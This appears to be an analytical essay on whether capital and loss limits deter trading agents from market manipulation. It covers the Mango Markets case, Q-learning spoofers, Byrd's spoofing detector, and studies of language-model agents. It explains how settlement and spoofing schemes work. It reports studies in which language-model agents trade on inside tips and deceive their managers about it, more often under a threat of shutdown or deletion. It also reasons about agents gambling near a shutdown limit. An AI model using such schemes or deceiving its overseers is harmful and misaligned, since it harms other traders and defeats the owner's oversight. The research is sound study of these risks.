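The agent profits most by buying 7,300 shares, so a cap that cut its purchase from 10,000 shares to 7,300 would increase its profit. It still makes money if it buys only 100 shares, which cost about $1,000. But if the contract covered no more than 400 shares, no purchase would be profitable. A cap on money alone is likely to restrict the wrong part of the scheme, the share purchase rather than the contract, because the contract ties up only $15,000 if the broker asks for a 10% deposit, while the 10,000 shares tie up $105,000.

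A tight enough cap on both the shares and the contract can make manipulation unprofitable. If the agent must always keep the contract at one and a half times its shares, it breaks even at 800 shares and loses money below that.

To manipulate a contract's settlement price for profit, the agent first needs someone to sell it the contract. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi explained why someone would in a 1992 paper on cash-settled futures. In their model, people trade futures for many reasons, and others in the market can't tell which buyer intends to move the settlement price. A manipulator who knows nothing about the asset's value can therefore expect to profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset itself. The expected profits fall towards zero as more manipulators compete.

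The harm to others can far exceed the agent's capital. If contracts on a million shares settle at the same price, a $1 rise in that price moves $1 million from one group of people to another, and most of the people in these groups have never traded with the agent.

### Mango Markets

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used an outside position to take more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts (code that carries out transactions automatically). Eisenberg was a person, not a trading agent, but the records of his trades show unusually clearly how little money such a scheme can require. The details come mostly from allegations by two US regulators, in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023).

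Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and put $5 million in each. One account then bought perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own token, from the other. Perpetual futures are contracts that gain or lose with an asset's price and never expire. The position covered 488 million tokens, when only about 500 million were in circulation. MNGO traded at about 4 cents, so each side of the position was worth about $19 million.

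Mango valued these contracts at the average MNGO price on three other exchanges. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three within half an hour, and prices there rose to 13, 45 and 91 cents. The price on Mango reached 54 cents. His long position now appeared to be worth over $200 million, and Mango let him borrow against it. He withdrew $114 million in other cryptocurrencies by the CFTC's count, nearly everything available on the platform. The token then fell to about 2 cents.

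The purchases that moved the price were small. On the exchange where the price reached 45 cents, Eisenberg spent about $75,000. The SEC lists his orders on what appears to be the same exchange. In the first 37 seconds he bought 260,000 tokens for about $26,000, which used up the low-priced sell offers. Half a minute later he bought 25 tokens for about $11, or 45.5 cents each, more than ten times the price when he started.

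He bought just over 4.5 million tokens across the exchanges. At 91 cents each they would have cost $4.1 million, so he needed about $14 million at most, including the deposits on Mango. *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, reports that he later returned $67 million. That leaves about $47 million of the $114 million, before subtracting what he put in.

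A small enough capital limit would have stopped him. His first two purchases on that exchange totaled about $2,500 and were made at around 4 cents, so an agent with $1,700 would hardly have moved even that exchange's price. A ban on borrowing would not have been enough, because with $5 million he could still have held contracts on about 131 million tokens and shown a paper gain of about $66 million at the same final price. Capping the share of the token supply that one person's contracts could cover would have reduced the gain much more.

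The limit on his losses did not protect anyone else. The short account lost about $245 million on paper, but it held only $5 million, which the CFTC notes was the most he could lose. Nobody could have paid the matching gain on the long account, yet Mango accepted that gain as collateral for assets that belonged to other customers.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry the commodities charges.

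The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong venue. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. It didn't matter to that assessment that Mango's code had allowed the scheme. The wire fraud charge required a false statement, and the judge found none, because Mango's software had measured the collateral's value itself and the platform had no terms requiring borrowers to repay.

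Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued in a brief filed in December 2025 that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. On 16 November 2026, another judge relied on the Eisenberg ruling when she acquitted two brothers who had taken about $25 million from automated trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. The law firm Steptoe's account of that case, *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), cites the ruling and mentions no decision on the appeal.

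The second judge distinguished the brothers' conduct from spoofing on regulated markets. Those markets forbid orders that a trader intends to cancel, so placing one can count as a false statement. On a platform without such rules, the threat of prosecution for fraud is less certain, and preventing manipulation depends more on how the platform limits positions and values collateral.

### Adding up accounts and agents

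None of the platforms where Eisenberg traded knew everything he was doing. Mango didn't know that one person was behind both accounts. He used a false name on one outside exchange, and on another he gave no name and appeared to be in Poland. The settlement scheme above could work the same way, with the shares at one broker and the contract at another. Each account might stay within its own capital limit, and neither broker would see how the trades were connected.

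A capital limit therefore has to cover everything that one owner or one agent controls. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks from agents that handle money, defines an autonomous financial agent partly by the wallets, accounts and payment credentials it holds, and an agent can have more than one of each. The survey also describes ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that would give agents verifiable identities and spending limits, but few were using it by early 2026. Even a verified identity would not be enough if the owner could run a second agent under another identity.

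The effect of a limit also depends on how positions and profits are added up. In the settlement example, adding the two positions together makes a capital limit stricter, because 10,000 shares and a contract on 15,000 count as 25,000. Adding the profits together makes a loss limit weaker, because the contract's gain offsets the loss on the shares. Eisenberg's accounts held long and short positions of the same size, so a check on his net position would have shown zero, while a check that ignored direction would have shown $38 million of contracts.

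Agents with different owners can also have the same effect as one large trader without planning to, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash. Buying the 10,000 shares in the settlement example costs $105,000, which 62 accounts with $1,700 each could cover together. If 62 such agents buy at about the same time, those that buy early benefit from the others' purchases. Limits on individual owners would not prevent this. A broker could cap how much of one company's stock its customers' agents buy in total, but that would also block purchases made for good reasons.

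### Limits on the traders who would correct the price

Arbitrageurs, who buy what is underpriced and sell what is overpriced, are the traders best placed to stop a manipulator, but they need capital too. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why arbitrageurs may run short of capital when prices are most distorted. Most of them manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. When a wrong price moves further from the correct one, the arbitrageur's position shows a loss and clients withdraw their money. The arbitrageur then has to close the position just when it offers the largest profit. The paper is about prices distorted by investors' mistakes, but deliberate distortion causes the same difficulty.

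Suppose an arbitrageur knows that the share in the settlement example is worth $10. After the manipulator has bought 6,000 shares and raised the price to $10.60, the arbitrageur sells 2,000 shares short at an average of $10.50, which lowers the price to $10.40. The manipulator keeps buying. At $10.75 the arbitrageur has a paper loss of $500, which reaches its loss limit and triggers a stop-loss order to buy back the 2,000 shares. The buyback raises the price to $10.95, and the manipulator's last 500 shares raise it to $11. The arbitrageur has lost about $700 despite valuing the share correctly, and the settlement price is the same as if the arbitrageur had never traded.

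The arbitrageur could have kept the price near $10 with enough capital to sell 10,000 shares short and hold the position until settlement, and the contract would have paid almost nothing. Putting the same loss limit on every trader would restrict the arbitrageur more than the manipulator, because until settlement the arbitrageur shows a loss and the manipulator shows a profit.

Caps on position size are less of a problem. Twenty arbitrageurs who can each sell 500 shares do as much to hold the price down as one who can sell 10,000. A manipulator who has to stay hidden, however, can't easily recruit nineteen others. But all twenty arbitrageurs need to know the price is wrong, and a manipulator who buys in the last few minutes before settlement gives them little time to find out.

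## Do learning algorithms discover manipulation, and do losses turn them away from it?

A learning algorithm estimates what each action earns, and it chooses between manipulative and honest trades on those estimates alone. Whether losses turn it away from manipulation therefore depends on how much a bad outcome lowers an estimate. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, is a clear example.

### How one loss changes a Q-learning trader

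A Q-learning trader keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. A state is a short description of the situation, such as "holds shares, has no open orders". The number, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow if the trader takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. After every action the algorithm corrects the number:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in the next state − old value).

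The discount makes later rewards count for less and is usually just below 1. The learning rate sets how much the latest experience counts relative to earlier ones. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Goldstein also describes a setting for how often the algorithm explores, or tries an action other than the one with the highest estimated value. The algorithm usually explores less as its estimates become more reliable during training.

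The spoofer from the previous section gains $50 when its fake bid works and loses $1,250 when somebody trades with the fake bid. It posts the bid in the first step, then sells its shares and cancels the bid in the second. If every attempt so far has worked, both steps have a value of $50, while selling without a fake bid has a value of $0. In this example, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 1.

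Now somebody trades with the fake bid. The loss arrives in the second step, so it changes the value of that step first:

50 + 0.1 × (−1,250 − 50) = −80.

The value of posting the bid is still $50. It changes only on the next attempt, when posting earns nothing by itself and leads to a step that now has a value of −$80:

50 + 0.1 × (0 − 80 − 50) = 37.

The loss lowered the value of posting a fake bid from $50 to $37, still above $0, so the agent continues to spoof. If every later attempt succeeds, what happens next depends on the learning rate, because the old loss keeps feeding back from the second step to the first.

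| Learning rate | Value of posting, one attempt after the loss | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $46.75 | Keeps spoofing, since the value never falls below $25 |
| 0.1 | $37 | Gives up after nine more attempts |
| 0.2 | −$2 | Gives up after one more attempt |

If one attempt in ten failed, spoofing would lose $80 an attempt on average, and an agent with any of these learning rates would eventually abandon it. If only one in a hundred fails, spoofing is profitable, and the agents that abandon it have underestimated its value. They are also unlikely to correct this error, because the algorithm tries an undervalued action only when it happens to explore, whereas it tries an overvalued one again and so corrects the estimate.

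So algorithms learn fairly reliably from losses to avoid manipulation when it loses money on average. When it makes money on average, a loss may still lead an algorithm to avoid it, but only through a mistake that depends on settings nobody chose to prevent manipulation.

### When the training is over

All of this assumes that the algorithm is still learning. A developer also has good reason to end the training and freeze the table, because an algorithm that keeps learning is no longer the one the developer tested. After that, a loss of $1,250 reduces the account balance but leaves the value of posting a fake bid at $50, so the agent will go on posting fake bids unless it is retrained.

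An algorithm with fixed values can still react to a loss if the loss is part of the state. In the simulated market of Zhou and colleagues, for example, the large trader's seven inputs include its own profit and loss. But training produced this reaction because it was profitable. A trader might respond to losses by selling more slowly and still start the next round of manipulation on schedule.

An algorithm that trains in a simulator loses no real money, so it can lose millions of times until it finds a manipulation that works, then start trading real money with $1,700 and a finished strategy. A capital limit on the real account does not affect that search. It would make the search expensive only for an algorithm that learns in the market itself.

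### Strategies that nobody programmed

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm instead of Q-learning. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who combined an estimate of the share's true value with recent price trends and some randomness. Another trader had 800 opportunities to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists of this trader's 800 choices. Each generation, it ran the market once with each list, kept the 400 most profitable lists and altered the others, partly by mixing in pieces of the best ones and partly at random. Over 1,500 generations, it ran the market 15 million times.

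The winning list bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. Ordinary traders who followed the trend kept the price rising after the program had almost stopped buying, and the program sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta had not given it a trading strategy. Losses played a different part here than in Q-learning. They made a list less likely to survive but didn't teach it anything, and the strategy that survived was manipulation.

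Mizuta repeated the search without letting the program's trades affect prices, as in a backtest. In the best list, the program mostly bought while the price was below the share's true value, which is ordinary investing. Mizuta concludes that accidental manipulation is not a concern as long as developers train on past prices.

This is only limited reassurance, because careful developers add a formula for price impact to their backtests, since results without one look too good. If Huberman and Stanzl showed that formula to be open to manipulation, the algorithm can discover manipulation in the backtest. An algorithm that keeps learning after its release will encounter price impact in the real market anyway.

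Mizuta acknowledges that the experiment shows little more than that a learning algorithm can discover manipulation. He ran the whole search with price impact only once. The ordinary traders used the same random numbers in each of the 15 million runs, so the winning list fits a single course of events and would be useless in another. The program could hold any number of shares, so the experiment can't show how a capital limit would have changed the result.

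### How much practice does it take?

Tsaknaki and colleagues gave a learning algorithm far less training, only 500 rounds. Each round had 20 chances to buy or sell and a forced trade at the end to close the position. The algorithm's only inputs were the time, the price and its own holdings. It used neural networks instead of a table, so it could choose any quantity up to 15 shares. The market followed a formula in which permanent impact is even further from linear than under the square-root rule, so an order ten times as large moved the price only 26% more.

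They then held the strategy fixed and tested it on 1,000 new rounds. For comparison, they built a trader that knew the right formula but had to estimate the formula's parameters from 500 or 5,000 past orders. The table gives the average profit per round in ten-thousandths of a price unit.

| Random price movement per step | Learning algorithm, 500 rounds | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders | Best strategy found with full knowledge |
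|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At the high level, chance could explain the learning algorithm's profit. At the other two levels it made money reliably, but only about a fifth of what was available. The trader with the formula and 500 orders lost money at every level. It had the correct theory of manipulation but poor estimates, and nothing in its design would have made it stop, so losses may not be a reliable deterrent.

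Even the profitable strategy would have lost money in about 47% of its rounds at the medium level, assuming the results follow a bell curve, because its average gain was so small compared with the random movement of the price. A single loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether the manipulation is profitable. A loss limit would sometimes stop this agent, but it would stop an honest trader with equally variable results nearly as often.

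One problem with the evidence is the reward. At each step the algorithm received the price times the quantity it bought, minus a trading cost, as if buying brought money in. So the reward favoured buying, and the rules forced the sale at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the algorithm sold first. The algorithm therefore didn't discover the direction of its trades, though it probably did discover their size. By their formula, buying equal amounts 20 times and selling everything at once is profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 shares, and the algorithm reduced its trades from much larger sizes during training.

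The other problem is that the simulation applies the high level of price movements to each of its 21 steps, although Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated that level from Microsoft's share price for the whole time a large order takes. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the medium level, at which the algorithm succeeded. The algorithm's failure at the high level is therefore weak evidence that manipulation fails under realistic conditions.

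Zhou and colleagues evolved a much more elaborate strategy. Their large trader, controlled by a small neural network, faced 20,000 small traders who tended to follow recent prices. In a typical cycle it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up with wash trades for 38, sold for 130 and waited for 28. It completed 8 to 11 cycles in 2,000 trading days, earned 38% on average and made a profit in all 20 test runs. The search took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

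Most of the obvious strategies lost money in that market. Buying and holding lost 33%, and following the trend lost 4%. A trader that treated its losses as a reason to stop would have quit at that point, but the evolutionary search discarded the failed strategies and continued. The main text describes the final return as the only reward, but according to the supplement, some of the training added a bonus for completing cycles. The cycles didn't depend on this bonus, since retraining without it produced 6 to 11 cycles and a higher realised profit.

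Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained network in altered markets without retraining it. One at a time, they removed the limit on daily price changes, the effect of wash trades on the price, and a rule that kept small traders calm while the large trader sold. The network's return stayed between 37% and 40%. A fixed manipulation strategy can evidently stay profitable through some market changes, so a developer can't assume that losses will soon expose it.

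### Algorithms that learn to lose

The effect of a loss in benchmark manipulation depends on which gains and losses the developer counts. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market where only one trader, the manipulator, also held an outside position whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from the market's trades. The other traders followed simple, partly random rules. Some versions of the manipulator did too, while others used reinforcement learning with neural networks to learn a strategy.

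The manipulator did worse in the market when it manipulated but gained significantly more from the benchmark. The traders as a group, including the manipulator, also did worse in the market. With the manipulator's benchmark gain included, the group came out ahead, at the expense of third parties who held the other side of the benchmark contracts.

In Q-learning, whether losses turn the algorithm away from manipulation depends on how the reward is defined. If the reward is the profit of the trading account alone, buying at high prices just before settlement gets a low value and the algorithm stops doing it. If the reward also includes the outside position, a larger gain there offsets the loss and the value rises. It is normally sensible for an owner to measure an agent by the profit of the whole portfolio, but the trading loss then no longer teaches the agent to avoid the manipulation.

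### When losses discourage the wrong thing

The clearest evidence that past losses change what algorithms do comes from research on collusion. Goldstein describes two 2025 working papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In one paper's simulations, several Q-learning traders receive information about an asset's value and decide how aggressively to trade on it. If each pursues its own immediate profit, they all trade heavily, worsen the price for each other, and earn less than they would by trading less, as a cartel would.

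The algorithms often earned cartel-like profits, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. How this happened depended on the amount of random trading in the market. When there was little, the algorithms learned that holding back was more profitable, because aggressive trading moved the price past a threshold that made the others trade aggressively too. When there was a lot, they abandoned aggressive trading for good after some bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels, they didn't collude.

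Artificial stupidity occurs when several trading algorithms make the mistake from the spoofing example at once. The results of aggressive trading vary widely, so it eventually produces a large loss. Its estimated value then falls below that of cautious trading, and the algorithm hardly ever tries it again. In this case the abandoned behaviour was honest competition, and losing it made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Losses push algorithms away from whatever has recently gone badly, which isn't always the conduct a regulator wants to discourage.

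Losses may even push a learning algorithm toward manipulation. A spoofer whose bids are rarely filled earns small, steady profits, while a trader who bets on real information can be right on average and still lose heavily on a given day. An algorithm that overreacts to large losses would therefore keep spoofing and give up honest trading.

The other paper gives the algorithms a form of planning, so they anticipate how the market will develop instead of only reacting to past results. When good news raises the asset's value, these algorithms buy together, again without communicating, and drive the price well above the new value. They then sell to traders who follow the trend. Basic Q-learning didn't produce this pattern. One would expect this, because the scheme costs money before it earns any, and an algorithm that looks further ahead is less likely to treat the early cost as a failure. Goldstein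 doesn't give the size of the profits, so it's hard to judge how strong the effect is.

### Do simulated markets tell us about real ones?

None of these experiments took place in a live market. Goldstein argues that this is less of a weakness than it would be with people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than when their careers and savings are at stake, but an algorithm can't distinguish a simulation from a market. He therefore considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

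He is right about the algorithm. A Q-table with the same states and rewards makes the same choices wherever it runs. (A language-model agent is a harder case, since the text it reads may reveal that it is in a test.) But whether an experiment's results carry over also depends on how other traders react, which his argument barely addresses. Those reactions determine whether manipulation is profitable, and in these studies the researchers wrote the rules for the traders who lose.

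The rules that the other simulated traders follow often favor the manipulator. In Mizuta's market, the average ordinary trader gives recent price changes about a hundred times as much weight as true value. Mizuta defends the model by showing that it reproduces two features of real prices: extreme changes are more common than a bell curve allows, and turbulent periods cluster together. But many models can reproduce those features, and doing so doesn't show whether real investors would keep buying from a manipulator. In Zhou and colleagues' model, small traders lose money for 2,000 days and never change their rule. Real victims run out of money or learn, although new ones may replace them.

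Tsaknaki and colleagues model the market with a formula for price impact, so it has no victims who could learn. Their result applies to real trading only if permanent impact is non-linear, which is doubtful for heavily traded shares.

*Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) uses a simplified model of an order book to derive conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof. These conditions depend on quantities that can be estimated from real data, and the data from Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, favoured learning to spoof. Although the estimates come from a real exchange, the result still depends on the model being right about how other traders respond to a fake order.

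The lack of a known case from a live market isn't much reassurance either. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so a learning algorithm that had taught itself to spoof would look to them like any other account. The simulations are good evidence that common learning methods will find manipulation where it is profitable, but poor evidence of how often that is the case. Any dollar profits they report apply only to the simulated market.

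### A spoofer that learned, and an attempt to stop it

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) first let a Q-learning trader maximise its profit in a simulated market to see whether it would spoof, then changed the training to prevent spoofing. The market had 500 traders who placed partly random orders, 500 who compared the price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. The fast traders are the obvious targets for spoofing because a fake bid changes that balance.

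The learning trader could buy at the going price, place bids slightly below it, cancel, sell or wait. Each action is legal. The trader could hold only a fixed number of shares, so it couldn't raise its profit just by taking a bigger position. It trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then tested it on ten more.

| Trader | Average profit per day | Average daily loss of nine of the fast traders |
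|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | $517 | $1,654 |
| Learner that can't place waiting bids or cancel | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 750 shares | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 1,500 shares | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 2,500 shares | $61,764 | $756,587 |

The table leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately. The unrestricted learner could have made a few hundred dollars a day trading honestly, but it learned to spoof instead. Halving its bids from 1,500 shares to 750 cut the profit by 80%, but it still earned over 45 times as much as trading by the honest rules. So a limit on unfilled orders reduced the reward for spoofing here without making honest trading more profitable than spoofing. Cutting the bids from 2,500 shares to 1,500, however, would have doubled the profit.

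The fast traders lost much more than the spoofer gained. If Byrd's figures are averages per trader, the reading under which all gains and losses cancel out, the ten fast traders together lost about $5 million a day because of fake bids for 1,500 shares. The spoofer gained just over 2% of that. Most of the rest went to the thousand slower traders, whom the fast traders could normally exploit.

Losses didn't prevent any of this, though some were very large. Byrd describes these as rare but catastrophic and suspects that they occurred when other traders accepted the fake bids. He reports them from the evaluation and doesn't say how many occurred in training, where there may have been none. If such a loss occurs on one day in a hundred, ten days of training will include none about nine times out of ten. The learner's inputs also included a signal that selling now would lose more than the maximum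 permitted, but nothing forced the learner to sell.

To discourage the spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to detect it, using examples produced by a hand-written spoofing program. The detector reads one trader's last 20 orders and cancellations and returns a score between 0 and 1. On about 520,000 sequences not used in training, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. It gave the unrestricted learner an average score of 0.755.

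One remedy uses the score to shrink the reward. Whenever the learner closes a position at a profit, it receives

profit × (1 − detector score),

while losses count in full. With a score of 0.9, the $50 gain in the earlier example shrinks to $5, and the $1,250 loss stays as it is. Spoofing then stops paying once one bid in 251 is filled, where before it took one in 26. A spoofer with one failure in a hundred now loses on average, and Q-learning turns away from it. In effect, the detector takes away the profit that had drowned out the losses.

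Byrd's other remedy, action reranking, adjusts the values of possible actions when the algorithm chooses between them. The detector scores the recent orders as they would look after each action, and the algorithm multiplies that action's value by one minus the score. It then chooses at random, favoring actions with higher adjusted values. Because reranking doesn't rely on changing the table, it can keep working after training. However, if spoofing has already lost money, the adjustment makes it more attractive. For example, an action worth −$80 with a score of 0.9 gets an adjusted value of −$8.

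| Learner | Average profit per day | Detector score | Average daily loss of nine of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, bids for 2,500 shares | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| With reduced profits | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| With action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Both remedies cut the detector score by about 90% or more and eliminated the catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that the trader stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The comparison slightly favors the remedies, because 2,500 shares was not the unrestricted learner's best size. The corrected learners earned about a sixth of the unrestricted learner's best profit.

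The larger doubt is how the corrected learners earned their profit. They made around forty times as much as the honest traders, and the ten fast traders together still lost some $770,000 a day, compared with $14,000 when the learner couldn't cancel orders. Byrd defines spoofing by the detector's score and acknowledges that his method can only discourage what the detector recognises. Some of the extra profit may have come from honest use of waiting bids, which the restricted learner didn't have. But the fast traders were still losing far more than they did to an honest trader, so the profit probably came at least partly from misleading them in a way that didn't resemble the hand-written spoofer.

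## How does a language-model agent behave when it is losing?

Unlike a Q-learning trader that is still learning, a language-model agent with fixed weights receives information about a loss only as text, which can reach it by several routes.

### How a loss reaches the agent

An agent can learn that it is losing most directly from its account statement. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models real money to trade contracts on the outcomes of events. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received its cash balance, the current value of its open positions, its profit or loss on contracts that had recently paid out, and a summary of its recent patterns of losing and winning. The developers chose to include this information, and an agent that sees only current prices and holdings may not notice that it is losing.

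Stored memory can let a loss influence an agent's later decisions. The agents in Prediction Arena could write notes and search them later, so one that kept losing on weather contracts could leave itself a warning. Xia and colleagues list this kind of reflection as one way trading agents adapt, along with retraining the model and letting the agent rewrite its own strategy code. Reflection works only if the agent draws the right lesson, which is hard when results are mostly noise, and later finds the note.

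*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that alter an agent's reported cash and profit or add invented trades to its stored record. An agent under such an attack could react to a loss that never happened or miss a real one.

The standing instructions in the prompt also affect how an agent responds to losses, because they shape what a loss means to it. An agent told it will be shut down after losing $1,000 has different reasons to act than one told to stop trading when it has no advantage. The owner can also rewrite the instructions after a loss, which doesn't depend on the model's own account of what went wrong but does require the owner to monitor the agent.

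### An agent with little left to lose

Suppose an owner will shut an agent down once its $5,000 account has lost $1,000. It has already lost $900, so it has $100 left before the shutdown. The agent can now spend $900 on event contracts that cost 50 cents each and pay $1 if the event happens. If the event has a 40% chance, the agent wins $900 with a probability of 40% and loses $900 otherwise. The owner expects to lose $180:

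0.4 × $900 − 0.6 × $900 = −$180.

But suppose the agent's score stops falling at the limit, so that losing $900 costs it no more than losing $100. By that measure, the same bet has an expected gain of $300:

0.4 × $900 − 0.6 × $100 = $300.

The closer an agent is to its loss limit, the worse the bets it has reason to accept. Economists call this risk shifting, or gambling for resurrection. They know it best from firms close to bankruptcy, whose owners keep the winnings from a gamble while the lenders bear most of the losses.

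| Money left before shutdown | Chance of winning above which the agent gains from the $900 bet |
|---|---|
| $900 | 50% |
| $500 | 36% |
| $100 | 10% |
| $10 | 1% |

The owner needs a chance above 50% in every row.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that a loss can exceed the limit. An event contract can fall from 50 cents to nothing at once, and a share can open far below the previous day's price. If the broker rejected every order that could lose more than the remaining $100, the agent could bet only $100, and the owner and the agent would both expect to lose $20.

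The other assumption is that the agent's score ignores losses beyond the limit. If the score counts the whole loss, the agent has the same reason as the owner to refuse the bet. It may also refuse if a shutdown would cost it future profits. If it expects to earn V dollars by continuing to trade, the bet is worth $300 − 0.6 × V, which is negative once V exceeds $500. A profit target has the opposite effect. An agent that faces shutdown unless it gains $900 by Friday has a reason to gamble even if no loss can overshoot the limit, because ending just short of the target is as bad for it as losing everything.

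A language-model agent with fixed weights gets no score while it trades, so these incentives can affect it only if the prompt describes them or earlier training left it with a tendency to act on them. The theory is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but only experiments can show whether models behave this way.

### Insider trading under pressure

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio under pressure to perform. The model also received a tip about an unannounced merger, and trading on such a tip is illegal. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, they reported that the model could trade on the tip and then hide the real reason from its manager.

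*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The agent sees a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip that a merger is about to raise its price. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to the manager, and then answers when the manager asks directly whether it knew of the merger. Single agents made the insider trade in 35.4% of runs. In 90.8% of those runs, they concealed or misrepresented the role of the tip in their report, and they nearly always kept up the deception when the manager asked.

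The pressure most similar to a loss limit was a threat that missing the firm's performance target would lead to layoffs, a shutdown and possibly the agent's deletion. Under that threat, the share of runs in which the agent made an insider trade depended heavily on its standing instructions.

| Instructions | Single agent | Team of three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Act lawfully, don't deceive, refuse to use inside information | 10% | 91% |
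| Manage the portfolio competently | 32% | 97% |
| Put returns and the firm's survival first | 46% | 98% |
| Maximise the objective, even by deceptive or unethical means | 77% | 96% |

For single agents, the threat of shutdown doesn't stand out from other kinds of pressure. Averaged over the four sets of instructions, they made the insider trade in 41.5% of runs under the threat, 45.4% when the scenario described detection as unlikely, and 22.1% when it described regulators as watching closely.

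Onyame and colleagues conclude that pressure for self-preservation can override restrictive instructions. That is a strong claim to base on a 10% rate in single agents, but the results from teams support it better. In each team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one made the decision. Teams given the lawful instructions traded on the tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs under the threat of shutdown. The rate under the other four kinds of pressure was only about 26%, calculated from the averages that Onyame and colleagues report. The division of roles can't explain that difference, since the roles were the same throughout. It may explain part of the gap between teams and single agents, because the information-gathering agent's job was to pass on private signals as well as public ones.

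In one version, the agent's record included an earlier refusal to act on the tip, on legal and ethical grounds. Single agents still made the trade in 33.1% of those runs, so an owner can't assume that an agent will stick to a decision in its own notes.

The test is better evidence of how agents behave under pressure than of how they behave when losing. The agents were short of a target, and a trade ahead of the merger promised a large profit, so a loss limit would not have been triggered.

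### Betting after a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100, and the model could stop at any time. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so on average players lost 10% of what they bet and did best by not playing.

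When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. Larger bets explain some of this, so Lee and colleagues also compared games in which the model always bet a set maximum with games in which it could bet any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over three models, free betting still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points, so a cap on each bet didn't remove the problem.

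They then gave one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a little more freedom at a time.

| Rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet every round | 2% |
| The model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

The model usually stopped at its first loss when its bet was fixed, but played for about 16 rounds when it could change the bet. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new bet after a loss. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that choice, because losing a $70 bet leaves only $30, which is a reason to stop whatever the model's attitude to losses. In a repeat of the test, the model also placed no bet in 44 of the 100 fixed-bet games.

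It is also uncertain whether the models were chasing losses, meaning raising their bets to win the money back. After one loss, models that could choose their bet size raised their bet as a share of the remaining balance by 58% on average. But that share rises even if the bet stays the same, because the balance has shrunk. A player who loses $20 out of $100 and then bets $20 again has raised the share from 20% to 25%, a 25% increase. The measure also counts every reduction as zero, which pushes the average up. After a win, a steady bet becomes a smaller share of the balance, yet the same measure still rose by 28%. The models may therefore have raised their bets after wins at least as much as after losses. The stronger finding is that they kept playing a losing game when they could choose how much to bet.

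The prompt changed how often the models went bankrupt. In a second game, the models chose between leaving and three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise its reward made no difference. Models raised their goals during play in almost half of the games where they set one, so the goals were poor stopping points. In the slot machine game, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed a gap.

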